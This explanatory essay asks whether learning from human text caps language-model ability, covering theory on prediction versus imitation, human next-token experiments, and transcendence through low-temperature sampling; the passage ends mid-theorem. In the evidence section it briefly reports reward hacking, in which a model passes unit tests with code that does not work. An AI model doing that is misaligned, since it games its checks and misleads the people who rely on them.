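# Does Training on Human Data Keep Language Models from Surpassing Humans?

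## The objection and the terms needed to test it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and its training begins with learning to predict text that people have written. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on these models. Many people conclude that a model trained to write as people write should, at best, write as well as people do. If they are right, learning from what humans produced puts an upper limit on a model's ability, a human-data ceiling, and progress in artificial intelligence (AI) should level off as models approach it.

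Researchers take the inference seriously too. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) starts from it and then looks for exceptions. The paper points out that a model and the people it learns from have different objectives. A chess player tries to win, while a model trained on records of chess games is rewarded for predicting the player's move, even when that move is a blunder. The model therefore gets no reward for playing better than the players.

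### How a language model is made

Developers collect a very large body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the weights so that the token that did come next gets a high probability. This is next-token prediction. The quantity that training pushes down is the cross-entropy loss:

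$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $T$ is the number of tokens, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ assigned to the token that actually appeared. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in its training text. If 60 percent of the people who write down the capital of Australia write Canberra and 40 percent write Sydney, and nothing earlier in the text indicates which kind of writer produced it, the best predictor assigns 0.6 to Canberra and 0.4 to Sydney. A model that assigned Canberra a probability of 1 would answer the geography question better, but its loss would be infinite the first time a writer put Sydney.

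This stage produces a base model. To generate text, a program draws a token according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats. A setting called temperature controls the draw without changing the model's weights. At temperature 1, the program uses the probabilities as the model learned them. At a lower temperature $\tau$, it favours the most probable token, usually by raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling. At a temperature of 0.1, Canberra's share in the example rises from 60 percent to about 98 percent.

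A base model only continues text, and it may well continue a question with five more questions, so developers train it further. Some of this training is again imitation learning, on demonstrations of good answers. The rest is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces its own outputs, each output receives a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more probable. The reward may come from people who compare answers, from a second model that has learned to predict their preferences, or from a verifier, which is a program that automatically decides whether an output is correct. Examples of verifiers are a set of unit tests for a piece of code and a proof checker for a formal proof. RL with a verifier is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It requires someone to write the tests or state the theorem, but it doesn't require a human-written solution.

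Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that over the preceding year the later stages of training began to match and overtake the general next-token stage in their use of computing power. An argument about imitation therefore covers only part of how a current model is trained.

### Three versions of the objection

People who say that a model cannot surpass its training data may mean any of three things, and a finding can weaken one of these claims without weakening the others.

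The target version of the objection is that training aims at imitation, and a perfect imitator performs as well as its sources. If those sources are many people of unequal skill, it reproduces the mixture, so its average score is the average of theirs, which is below that of the best person. Zhang and colleagues prove that such an imitator never beats its best source when it samples at temperature 1. This version assumes that the model converges on its sources' behaviour and then samples from what it learned without adjustment.

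The information version would survive even if both assumptions failed. On this version, a library contains only what its authors knew, whatever a model does with it. The exact counterpart in information theory is the data-processing inequality, by which processing data cannot increase the information it carries about an unknown quantity. Reading cannot reveal the result of a measurement that nobody has made and that no existing text bears on. The hard cases are conclusions that follow from what is in the library but that nobody has drawn. The axioms of arithmetic are in print, and in a sense so is every theorem that follows from them, though most of those theorems have no written proof. A defender of the information version can count all such consequences as already in the data. That makes the claim safe but much weaker, since a great deal of undiscovered mathematics and engineering would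 then fall within the limit it sets on models.

The feedback version of the objection concerns the later stages of training. When people supply the reward, a model can improve only in ways that they recognise as improvements. If two answers look equally good to the raters but one is better, training does not favour the better one. This limit is higher than the target version's wherever judging is easier than doing. That is often the case, since many people who could not write a good novel can tell one from a bad one. The 2018 research agenda *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* builds on that difference. It separates learning what to achieve, which relies on the user's feedback, from learning how to achieve it, which happens through trial and error in RL.

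*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which a cap of this kind applied. It used a labelling task chosen because base models were known to be far better at it than people. Five annotators agreed with one another perfectly and were right on 60 percent of 100 test examples. A method that used no human labels reached 80 percent accuracy, as high as training on the correct labels. Prompting with the annotators' labels fell short of what the model could do, and so did a commercially post-trained model. This is only one task, but in it the limit was the human labels rather than the base model's ability. The paper also includes a task designed to defeat the method, in which the preferred poems were those that mention the sun. No model could guess that preference without being told, so on some matters nothing can replace human feedback.

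### The case for experience

The fullest modern statement of the objection is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), a preprint of a chapter for an MIT Press book. Both writers specialise in RL. David Silver had a leading part in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and Richard Sutton is a Turing Award winner. They accept that imitating humans can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, and that it gave language models a breadth that earlier RL systems never had. One model can write poetry, solve physics problems and summarise legal documents. But they doubt that imitation alone can take a system past human level in many of the fields that matter, and they write that it has not done so yet.

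They give several reasons. The first is that most of the high-quality data that could still improve a strong model has been used or soon will be, and progress from human data alone is slowing. This argument is about the pace of progress, and it would hold wherever the ceiling was. Genewein and colleagues also list the shortage of data as a possible obstacle, but they think that training on data from a model's own interactions may get around it fairly smoothly. The next reason is the information version, that existing human data cannot contain new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs because these lie outside what people understand.

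Silver and Sutton state the objection to human feedback most sharply. They call an expert's score a prejudgement if the expert rates a model's proposal without seeing its results. They argue that relying on prejudgements usually leads to an "impenetrable ceiling", because the model cannot discover strategies that the rater undervalues. They add that a model that learns to reason from human examples may also learn human errors. A model trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago by Newtonian mechanics. People moved beyond both by making predictions and running experiments. Silver and Sutton argue that a model without any such contact with the world would become an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

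They propose instead that systems learn mainly from experience, meaning data that a system generates by acting in an environment and observing the result. Such a system would run for months or years in one continuous stream, whereas today's chatbots handle short, separate conversations. It would plan with a world model, a learned simulation that predicts the consequences of its actions. Most importantly, its rewards would be grounded, meaning that they would measure effects. A system searching for a stronger material could take its reward from simulated tensile strength, and one that teaches Spanish could take it from exam results. People could also supply grounded rewards, for example by eating a cake and reporting that it tasted good. An expert who scores the cake's recipe on paper is prejudging it. Users would also state goals in ordinary words, and a neural network would turn each goal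 into a combination of measurable signals, which the system would correct over time based on the users' satisfaction.

Silver and Sutton's main example from mathematics is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by RL against a proof checker. They also cite DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned to reason through RL. They define RL broadly, as any learning to reach a goal by trial and error, and they count these systems as early signs of the change they want. It is therefore unclear whether their argument targets a language model that undergoes extensive RLVR after its base training, although they sometimes write more bluntly that human-centred systems "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". Silver has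 since founded a company on the programme, Ineffable Intelligence, which Kahn (2026) reports was worth $5 billion in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*.

The paper's weaker claim is that grounded rewards are plentiful. The successes it cites come from games, simulators and formal proof, where a program can score the outcome exactly, and Silver and Sutton concede that earlier RL systems did not progress from these to open-ended problems. Their list of available signals includes likes, profit and exam results, all of which a system can raise without doing anything useful. Some good signals are also slow, such as the results of a drug trial, which can't be hurried. Genewein and colleagues treat the supply of reliable evaluation as an unsolved problem and think self-improving systems might stall or degenerate without it.

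### Four senses of "human level"

A ceiling at human level could refer to any of several levels of performance. The lowest is that of a typical person. Genewein and colleagues use this sense when they define artificial general intelligence as median human performance on most cognitive tasks. Models have passed this level on some tasks, such as guessing the next word of a text. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) reports that they are now much more accurate at this than people.

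The next standard above the typical person is the best living expert. AlphaGo met this standard in Go by beating the world's top players. It is a harder standard than scoring higher than the best single source a model learned from, which Zhang and colleagues call "transcendence". A program trained only on beginners' chess games could achieve transcendence and still lose to any club player.

Another standard of comparison is the combined knowledge of all authors. There may be no living person who can answer, unaided, a question that involves Hungarian contract law, the chemistry of adhesives and nineteenth-century shipbuilding, even though every part of the answer is in print. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that models trained to mimic people show abilities beyond those of any one person.

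The highest standard is everything humanity has discovered so far, and a correct proof of a previously unproved statement would exceed it. This standard rises as people discover more and their tools improve. To set a fixed standard, Genewein and colleagues describe superintelligence as outperforming tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. That standard exceeds the experts' combined knowledge at the start, because they would discover a good deal in ten years.

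A system can meet one of these standards and fail another. A model might answer questions in fifty subjects, which no individual could do, but lose to a specialist in each. A Go program may play moves that centuries of human study had missed but be unable to write a letter. Results also vary within a single standard. *HUME* (2025) compared human annotators with 13 embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare their meanings. The annotators came fourth overall, but they did best on sentiment in languages other than English and on similarity of meaning in Arabic. When models beat the annotators, it was often on data the annotators disagreed about, so a high score may reflect quirks of the dataset.

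Each version of the objection sets a different ceiling on what a model can do. In the target version, the ceiling is at or below the level of the best source in the data. In the information version, it is the combined knowledge of everyone who wrote the data. In the feedback version, it is whatever the model's judges can recognise as good, which may be more or less than the writers knew together.

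### What counts as evidence

The target version of the objection is about imitation, so it is best tested on models trained only to imitate, using data in which the skill of every source is known. Mathematics can establish what a perfect imitator would do under given assumptions, and experiments can show whether real models, which imitate imperfectly, behave the same way. A chatbot's win over a doctor or a lawyer is harder to interpret because the chatbot has also been trained with RL. The win shows that the finished system did better than that person at that task, but not which stage of training was responsible.

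Even high exam scores are weak evidence about the information version, because somebody wrote the answer key. A result that no human had is stronger evidence, provided that someone can establish that it is both correct and new. How the system reached the result also matters. If it worked only from published premises, the result is a consequence that nobody had drawn, and the status of such consequences is disputed. If it ran experiments, it took in information from outside the text, which the information version does not rule out. Self-play, in which a system generates its own opponents or problems, and training on synthetic data, which is text written by a model, raise the same question of where any new information came from.

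Comparing fields that have a verifier with fields that do not is a useful test of the feedback version. This version gains support if models outdo experts only in code, formal proof and games. It loses support if models rewarded according to human opinion outdo the people who gave the opinions, as measured by something other than further opinion. However, a verifier checks only what its author thought to check, so a model can learn to pass the unit tests with a program that does not do the job. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it can produce the same high scores as real skill.

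## Theory: is predicting human text harder than writing it?

The target version of the objection assumes that predicting people's text perfectly takes no more ability than those people had. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, argued that this is false in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). GPT (generative pre-trained transformer) is OpenAI's name for its language models. Yudkowsky considers the task of predicting the next word of every text on the internet. He thinks its difficulty goes beyond human intelligence, even that of the smartest person who ever posted anything, because predicting text is a different task from writing it. Whatever word a writer puts down, the result is human text, but a predictor has to give a high probability to the word this writer chose, from only the earlier words.

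Prediction is also harder because people may spend hours or days on a passage, while a model computes each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers. A predictor must also anticipate which mistakes people will make. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress playing a muddled character. She can guess the character's mistakes without being equally prone to them.

### The factoring example

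Yudkowsky supposes that somewhere on the internet there is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes themselves, such as "8051, 83, 97". The writer started with 83 and 97 and multiplied them, which a schoolchild can do. The predictor is given 8051 first and has to find 83. It could divide 8051 by each prime in order, which would take 23 divisions because 83 is the twenty-third prime. One more division then gives 97.

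This extra work lowers the loss. A predictor that cannot factor might treat all 21 two-digit primes as equally likely. It then assigns 83 a probability of 1/21, which adds ln 21, or about 3.0, to its total loss on the line. A predictor that can factor, and that has learned the writer's habit of putting the smaller prime first, incurs no loss on 83.

A computer can multiply two primes of hundreds of digits in a tiny fraction of a second. Nobody has published a way for an ordinary computer to recover two well-chosen primes of that size from their product in any practical time, and RSA encryption depends on this. Yudkowsky accepts that no GPT will predict lines that give such a product before its primes, but he argues that a predictor can keep lowering its loss by improving far beyond the writer's abilities. Cryptographic hashes are similar. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes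 quickly from a text, but nobody can feasibly recover the text from it. If a page prints the hash first, a reader has no feasible way to predict the text that follows.

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives a formal example in which predicting text is harder than writing it, using strings of the form "The prime factors of m are p₁ × p₂". A program that composes the whole string at once can pick the primes, multiply them and write everything down in a reasonable time. A model that writes token by token must write m before its factors. If factoring is as hard as cryptographers believe, then for long enough strings the outputs of every such model differ from the true distribution by a statistical distance of at least 0.99, where 1 means no overlap. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) describes a similar, earlier result for strings built from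 hard logic puzzles. Comparing the probabilities of two finished strings can be easy even when computing the probability of the next symbol is intractable.

Ordinary prose also puts results before causes, as Tom Shlomi noted in a comment under Yudkowsky's essay. A headline comes before its story, and a theorem comes before its proof, which the mathematician may have found first. In such cases, the writer started out knowing something that the predictor has to work out.

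### Text that the world decided

The author in the factoring example knew the answer, but authors often write down things they could not have predicted. When scientists write the results section of a paper, they report what their instruments showed, and if they could have predicted it, they would have had little need for the experiment. Similarly, events determine the numbers in share price data, server logs and weather records, even though a person or program put them on the internet.

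The forum post *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* argues that predicting human text perfectly would require modelling more than the humans who wrote it. The opposing view it considers is that a model could predict all human text by modelling its writers, and so needs no knowledge that humans lack. For instance, nobody knows the genome of the next pandemic virus, so that genome is not on the internet and a model gains nothing by knowing it. The post replies that humans are only the last step in the process that produced the text. A perfect predictor would also have to model everything they observed and copied down, including the moves of chess programs that play better than any person.

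*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* uses a historical example to show what such a predictor might gain. The page is on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In the late 1500s, the astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of Mars night after night, but he never found the laws of planetary motion. Johannes Kepler later worked out from Brahe's data that the planets move in ellipses. A model that had to predict each new entry in Brahe's journal would get a lower loss if it contained something equivalent to Kepler's discovery, even though no author in its training data had made that discovery.

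Kepler's laws would be one of the undrawn conclusions that trouble the information version. Some of what looks unpredictable really is, however. Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, write the expected loss as a sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = H(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$$

Here $P$ is the true distribution of the text and $Q$ is the model's. The entropy $H(P)$ is the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model is from perfect, and only this part can shrink. Almost all of the error in predicting the orbit of Mars is divergence, which a better model can remove. The error in predicting tomorrow's share price is probably mostly entropy, so price records support the argument less than they seem to.

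### Asking for a person who does not exist

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made a related argument in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, who had suggested that next-token prediction might only match human performance. Sutskever replied that predicting people well means understanding what produces their behaviour, such as their thoughts, feelings and ideas. A model that learned this from ordinary people could recombine it. If asked what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do, the model might extrapolate to the answer even if no such person had ever lived. He thought this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

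A low loss alone is not enough to support the argument. If a passage on the internet claims to quote the wisest person alive, an admirer or a novelist probably wrote it, and a perfect predictor of internet text would continue it as that writer would. A commenter under *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* imagines a prompt that announces an extensively verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, and speculates that a model might then supply a valid proof. It might instead supply a faulty one, since such announcements have usually introduced faulty proofs. Training fixes a model's predictions only for text like its training text. For other text, the output depends on how the network generalises, which Sutskever was guessing about. In a later interview, he and Patel discussed why humans generalise better than models.

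### Why training may stop short of the minimum

In a long critical comment under Yudkowsky's essay, the AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit agrees that the prediction task has no cap at human level. He objects to the essay's closing claim that the task of a GPT is harder than being an actual human, which Yudkowsky calls a "naked mathematical truth". Kulveit writes that human brains also learn by prediction, since part of their work is to reduce errors in predicting sensory input, and that this task is just as open-ended in the limit. He gives the example of a friend who analysed collider data for the discovery of the Higgs boson, which meant predicting the combined outcome of a vast number of particle collisions. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* draws the same parallel between predicting tokens and predicting sense data. Since people have this open-ended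 task but not unlimited ability, the task alone doesn't guarantee unlimited ability.

Kulveit argues that what a system learns depends on how it uses its limited resources. Predicting someone's systematic errors may take the least computation if the model runs the same faulty procedure, in which case it would share some of that person's confusion. Random errors are like lottery numbers, which no realistic amount of intelligence can predict. We therefore can't infer much about what a model will learn from the fact that some targets are very hard to predict.

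Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, illustrated this with a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees an RSA-encrypted copy of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program that ignores the encrypted message and plays at random still wins a third of the time, so playing such a difficult game doesn't show that a program is intelligent.

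Christiano also asked whether a model develops its abilities in order to predict people, or gets them by predicting what people would say. His test compares asking the model to predict how a news story will turn out with asking it to predict the words of a person reasoning step by step about the same question. If the second gives better answers, much of the model's useful ability consists of reasoning steps copied from people. He expected AI to transform society while this was still an open question. A model that copies human methods may still outperform people by carrying them out faster or with fewer mistakes.

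The difficulty may also lie in finding a good predictor. In *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting*, Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade (2025) studied sequences that a simple machine can recognise by reading one symbol at a time and keeping track of a fixed number of states. Their learner is given valid examples and told which symbols could come next at every point in each. They prove that even with this information, learning such machines is computationally hard in general, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Factoring is hard even when the method is known, whereas the predictor here would be small and fast once found. However, no efficient training method is guaranteed to find it.

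Papadopoulos and colleagues found a related shortfall in real text. They trained pairs of identical models on the same data, one to predict the next token and the other to predict the previous one. By the rules of probability, both directions have the same minimum loss. In English, the forward model reached a loss of 2.88 and the backward model 2.902, a gap of 0.76 percent. In French, the gap was 2.65 percent. At least one model in each pair must therefore have stopped above the minimum. The gap widened when the models were given more context, and it was much smaller in the smallest models.

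### Ability in the model and ability in its output

Suppose that training did reach the minimum. The model's output could still be full of human errors, because a perfect predictor continues a poor essay as its author would. The capital of Australia serves again as an example. Suppose that half the people who write about it know the answer, while the other half write Canberra only 20 percent of the time. Together they write Canberra 60 percent of the time. A good predictor also uses the earlier text $c$ to infer what kind of writer $w$ it is dealing with:

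$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_w p(w \mid c)\, p(x \mid w, c)$$

The probability of Canberra rises to about 93 percent if the earlier text is ten times as likely to come from a knowledgeable writer as from an ignorant one, and falls to about 27 percent if the odds are reversed. The model's weights store the same information in both cases, so a wrong answer gives only a lower bound on what the model could do. A different prompt or further training might bring out more. Sampling at low temperature, which favors the most probable token, can also remove some errors that individual writers make.

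Hidden ability is easy to claim, however, and has little practical value until someone can elicit it. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* proposes a reasonable standard for chess. Under that standard, a model has learned the game if part of its network works as a chess engine, or if someone could build a short, fast engine by querying the model for moves.

Yann LeCun, then at Meta, had a separate objection to generated text, which a commenter under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* described in 2023. A model learns to continue text that people wrote, but when it generates, it continues its own. Each mistake takes it further from its training data. If every token has an independent chance $e$ of an unrecoverable error, $n$ tokens are all correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. At an error rate of 1 percent, a 100-token answer has a 37 percent chance of containing no such errors, and halving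 the error rate only doubles the length of answer that has the same chance. The conclusion depends on errors being unrecoverable, and other commenters replied that models already corrected some of their mistakes when they reasoned in writing or received a second prompt to check their work. The argument also assumes training by pure imitation, whereas in RL a model learns from text it generated itself.

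### People and models at the same game

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, tested people on the task language models are trained to do. They recruited sixty participants from their laboratory's staff and advisers and from a Facebook group. Participants read passages of web text, guessing each next token and then seeing the correct answer. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29 percent of the time on average. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, scored 56 percent. Even GPT-Neo-125M, a model about a thousandth of its size, beat every participant. Practice made little difference. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26 and 32 percent.

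Guessing the top token is not quite what models learn to do, since the loss depends on the whole distribution. A second experiment therefore estimated perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that a predictor is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. No one can state probabilities for a vocabulary of 50,000, but ratios are enough, because the probabilities must add up to 1:

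$$h(y \mid c) = \left(\sum_x \frac{h(x \mid c)}{h(y \mid c)}\right)^{-1}$$

Here $h$ is the human's probability, $y$ is the true token and $x$ runs over the vocabulary. Fifty-four participants compared the true token with one that GPT-2 small had generated, and chose one of eleven probabilities between 1 and 99 percent. The researchers estimated the sum from a sample of these comparisons. People again did worse than small models.

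The second result is weaker because it rests on only 120 passages, some players found the scoring hard to follow, and people are bad at stating calibrated probabilities. Both games also made participants think in tokens, which sometimes break words in odd places. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap in accuracy shrank considerably, though they could not tell how much the filter itself caused this. They also cite an earlier comparison on a podcast transcript, in which 50 people together scored 28 percent and GPT-2 scored 36 percent.

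These models are now old, and GPT-2 could not write as coherently as the people it beat at next-token prediction. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor must weigh all the plausible ones. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cautions that the result may reflect the models' broader general knowledge and does not settle whether they plan badly. The loss also counts every token equally. In the sentence "Nairobi is the capital of Kenya," people care whether a model can predict "Kenya," but predicting "of" counts just as much.

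Later comparisons have mostly measured how closely models' predictions resemble people's. Until about 2022, models that predicted text better also predicted people's reading times better. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* reports that the relationship has since reversed, because newer models can predict words that surprise human readers. It attributes this ability to memory. A child hears or reads at most 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas Llama 3, a Meta model, was trained on as many as 15 trillion. Many readers don't know that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo, and few can recite a passage they read some pages earlier, but a model can often recall both. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compares the words people supply for incomplete sentences with the predictions of the Pythia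 models. It measures agreement with people, so it does not update the 2022 scores.

### How far the argument reaches

Yudkowsky told Kulveit in the comments that he had meant to answer only the claim that training on human text cannot make a model smarter than the text. Kulveit agreed that the claim is wrong. The argument does prove that next-token prediction has no cap at human level, because a predictor that surpasses the people who wrote its training text can still lower its loss. It does not prove that training will produce such a predictor, or that text sampled from one would show what it can do. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* concedes the first point and adds that models trained on orbital paths have failed to apply Newton's mechanics. A model can keep lowering its loss by learning more names, idioms and repeated phrases without becoming a better scientist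 than the people who wrote its data.

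## Theory: when an imitator can outperform everyone it imitates

Even a perfect predictor can reproduce its sources' errors, so people don't usually expect an imitator to surpass its sources. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) notes that designers of imitation learning generally do not intend an agent to find better solutions than the expert it copies. Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem that supports this expectation, then show what has to change for the expectation to fail.

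### Experts, mixture and reward

Zhang and colleagues call everyone who produces training data an expert, however weak. Given an input $x$, such as a chess position, expert $i$ chooses an output $y$, such as a move, with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$. For each input in the training data, one of the $k$ experts supplies the output, and every expert is equally likely to be the one. The data as a whole therefore follow the mixture

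$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

A reward $r(x,y)$ measures how good an output is, for example by the chance of winning after a move. The model never sees this reward in training. The score of any player $f$, human or model, is its average reward over a set of test inputs:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{test}}}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim f(\cdot \mid x)}\,[r(x,y)]$$

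The learner is an ideal one. It has unlimited data and can represent any function, so it finds the predictor $\hat f$ with the lowest possible cross-entropy loss. Transcendence means that

$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

The standard here is the single expert with the highest average score over the whole test. A model can meet this standard and still do worse than a panel in which the most suitable expert answers each question.

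### Why plain sampling cannot beat the best expert

Proposition 1 states that this ideal learner never achieves transcendence at temperature 1. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the data, so $\hat f$ is the mixture $\bar f$. Sampling from the mixture has the same effect as picking an expert at random and letting that expert answer. The model's average reward is therefore the average of the experts' rewards, and an average cannot exceed its largest member:

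$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

If three players find the best move 30, 40 and 50 percent of the time, a perfect imitator of all three finds it 40 percent of the time, their average. This is the precise version of the objection addressed here. More data or computing power would not help, because the imitator already has as much of both as it can use.

The proof depends on every expert being equally likely to answer every input. If strong endgame players supplied most of the endgame moves, the weights in the mixture would vary by position, and the model's score would no longer be a plain average of the players' scores. Zhang and colleagues note that transcendence might then be possible without changing the temperature, but they leave that case to later work.

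### Turning the average into a vote

At a temperature near zero, the model almost always chooses the most probable output, which amounts to counting the experts' votes and taking the winner. By Proposition 2, the model beats its best expert at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if the winning choice earns a higher reward than that expert. This holds because the model's reward approaches that of the winning choice as the temperature falls.

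Suppose that every expert finds the best move in a position 40 percent of the time and makes each of three errors 20 percent of the time. At temperature 1, the model also finds the best move 40 percent of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, standard scaling squares each probability before rescaling, so the best move's share is

$$\frac{0.4^2}{0.4^2 + 3 \times 0.2^2} = \frac{0.16}{0.28} \approx 0.57$$

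At a temperature of 0.25, the exponent is 4, and the right move's share rises to about 84 percent. The model improves without learning anything new, because the lower temperature makes it less likely to reproduce errors that were each less common than the right move.

Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula from the standard one. Theirs uses $\exp(q_y/\tau)$, where $q_y$ is the probability of option $y$, while the standard formula replaces $q_y$ with its logarithm. In the example, their formula gives the best move a 29 percent probability at a temperature of 1 and 43 percent at 0.25. Both formulas put all the probability on the most probable option as the temperature approaches zero, so the propositions about low temperatures hold under either.

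The most common choice in a group of experts need not be any one expert's most common choice. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two experts who make opposite mistakes. If, say, both find the best move 40 percent of the time, but one otherwise always errs to the left and the other to the right, each expert's most common choice is an error. The mixture has 40 percent on the best move and 30 percent on each error. At a low enough temperature, a model trained on both experts will therefore choose the best move, while a model trained on only one will choose that expert's error.

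Propositions 3 and 4 describe sources for which the vote is always correct. In Proposition 3, a single expert plays perfectly except that, with some fixed probability, she picks an output at random. Her random picks are spread over all the options, so the best one remains the most likely, and a low enough temperature removes the noise. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) describes a similar noisy expert for mathematics, code and reasoning, where the ideal answer may be nearly fixed but the available teacher is often a large model that has not finished training and occasionally makes mistakes.

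Proposition 4 replaces the single expert with several specialists, each of whom plays perfectly on one part of the inputs and at random elsewhere. For example, ten such players might each master a different tenth of all positions. If every position has 20 legal moves, one of them best, each player finds the best move 14.5 percent of the time overall. In every position, the mixture of their moves assigns 14.5 percent to the best move and 4.5 percent to each of the others, so at temperature 1 the model does exactly as well as each player. At temperature 0.25 it finds the best move about 85 percent of the time, and near zero it plays perfectly. A single player who played perfectly a tenth of the time and at random otherwise would produce the same data, so Proposition 4 uses the same idea as Proposition 3. It also requires a test that covers at least two specialities, because on a test of only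 one, that specialist would already have a perfect score.

### When the sources share an error

People who do not know an answer seldom choose at random. Suppose that experts again find the best move 40 percent of the time, but the other 60 percent of their choices all go to the same tempting capture. At temperature 1, the model does as well as before. Lowering the temperature now makes it worse:

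| Temperature | Best move chosen, errors scattered over three moves | Best move chosen, one shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 1.7% |

The idea that a majority vote can be more accurate than the individual voters goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. His theorem covers majority votes between two options and assumes that the voters are competent and independent (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If 101 such voters are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time.

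*Odds Law* (2026) works out what happens without independence. Let $S$ stand for everything that the voters have in common in a given case, and let $p(S)$ be the chance that a voter is right in that case. As the number of voters $n$ grows,

$$P(\text{majority wrong}) \to P\!\left(p(S) < \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If a tenth of all questions contain a trap that catches most people, a vote of any size will get about a tenth of the questions wrong. Correlation between voters also makes a crowd act like a smaller one. If $\gamma$ is the correlation between two voters' answers, the vote share of $n$ voters varies as much as that of $n/(1+(n-1)\gamma)$ independent voters. At a correlation of 0.1, no crowd's vote share varies less than that of ten independent voters. Correlation alone only slows the approach to the right answer. The errors that more votes can't remove come from questions that the typical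 voter is more likely to get wrong than right.

Questions that most people get wrong are easy to find. In an example from a study by Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy, most people say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, when it is Harrisburg. Scientific American's *Hive Mind* reports that giving confident voters more weight does not solve the problem, because people are often just as confident when they are wrong. According to MIT News, the researchers also asked participants to predict how many others would say that Philadelphia is the capital. This gave their method information that is not in the votes, which are all that lowering a model's temperature can use.

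Language models share errors too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. On questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but a majority vote has no way to identify which one. The result shows how much correct information a vote can discard, although this vote was among finished models rather than the people who wrote the training data, and it counted weak and strong models equally.

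### Choosing the right source

Abreu and colleagues call the removal of scattered errors "skill denoising", and they add two other ways a model can beat all its sources. One of them, "skill selection", drops the assumption that all experts write about the same things equally often. The mixture then weights each expert's answers by $g(i \mid x)$, the probability that a text with input $x$ came from expert $i$, just as the predictor in the Canberra example weighted kinds of writer.

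Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90 percent of questions correctly in their own field and 30 percent in the other's. On a test divided evenly between the two fields, both score 60 percent. If each writes 80 percent of the text in their own field, a perfect imitator sampled at temperature 1 answers correctly with probability $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3$, or 78 percent. It beats both of them, which Proposition 1 ruled out for sources who write equally about everything. The imitator would score 60 percent if the two wrote equal amounts about both fields, and 42 percent if each wrote 80 percent of the text in the other's field.

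Theorem 2.1 gives a general condition for two experts, $a$ and $b$. With $r_x(f)$ for the expected reward of $f$ on input $x$, transcendence requires that

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{test}}}\big[(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

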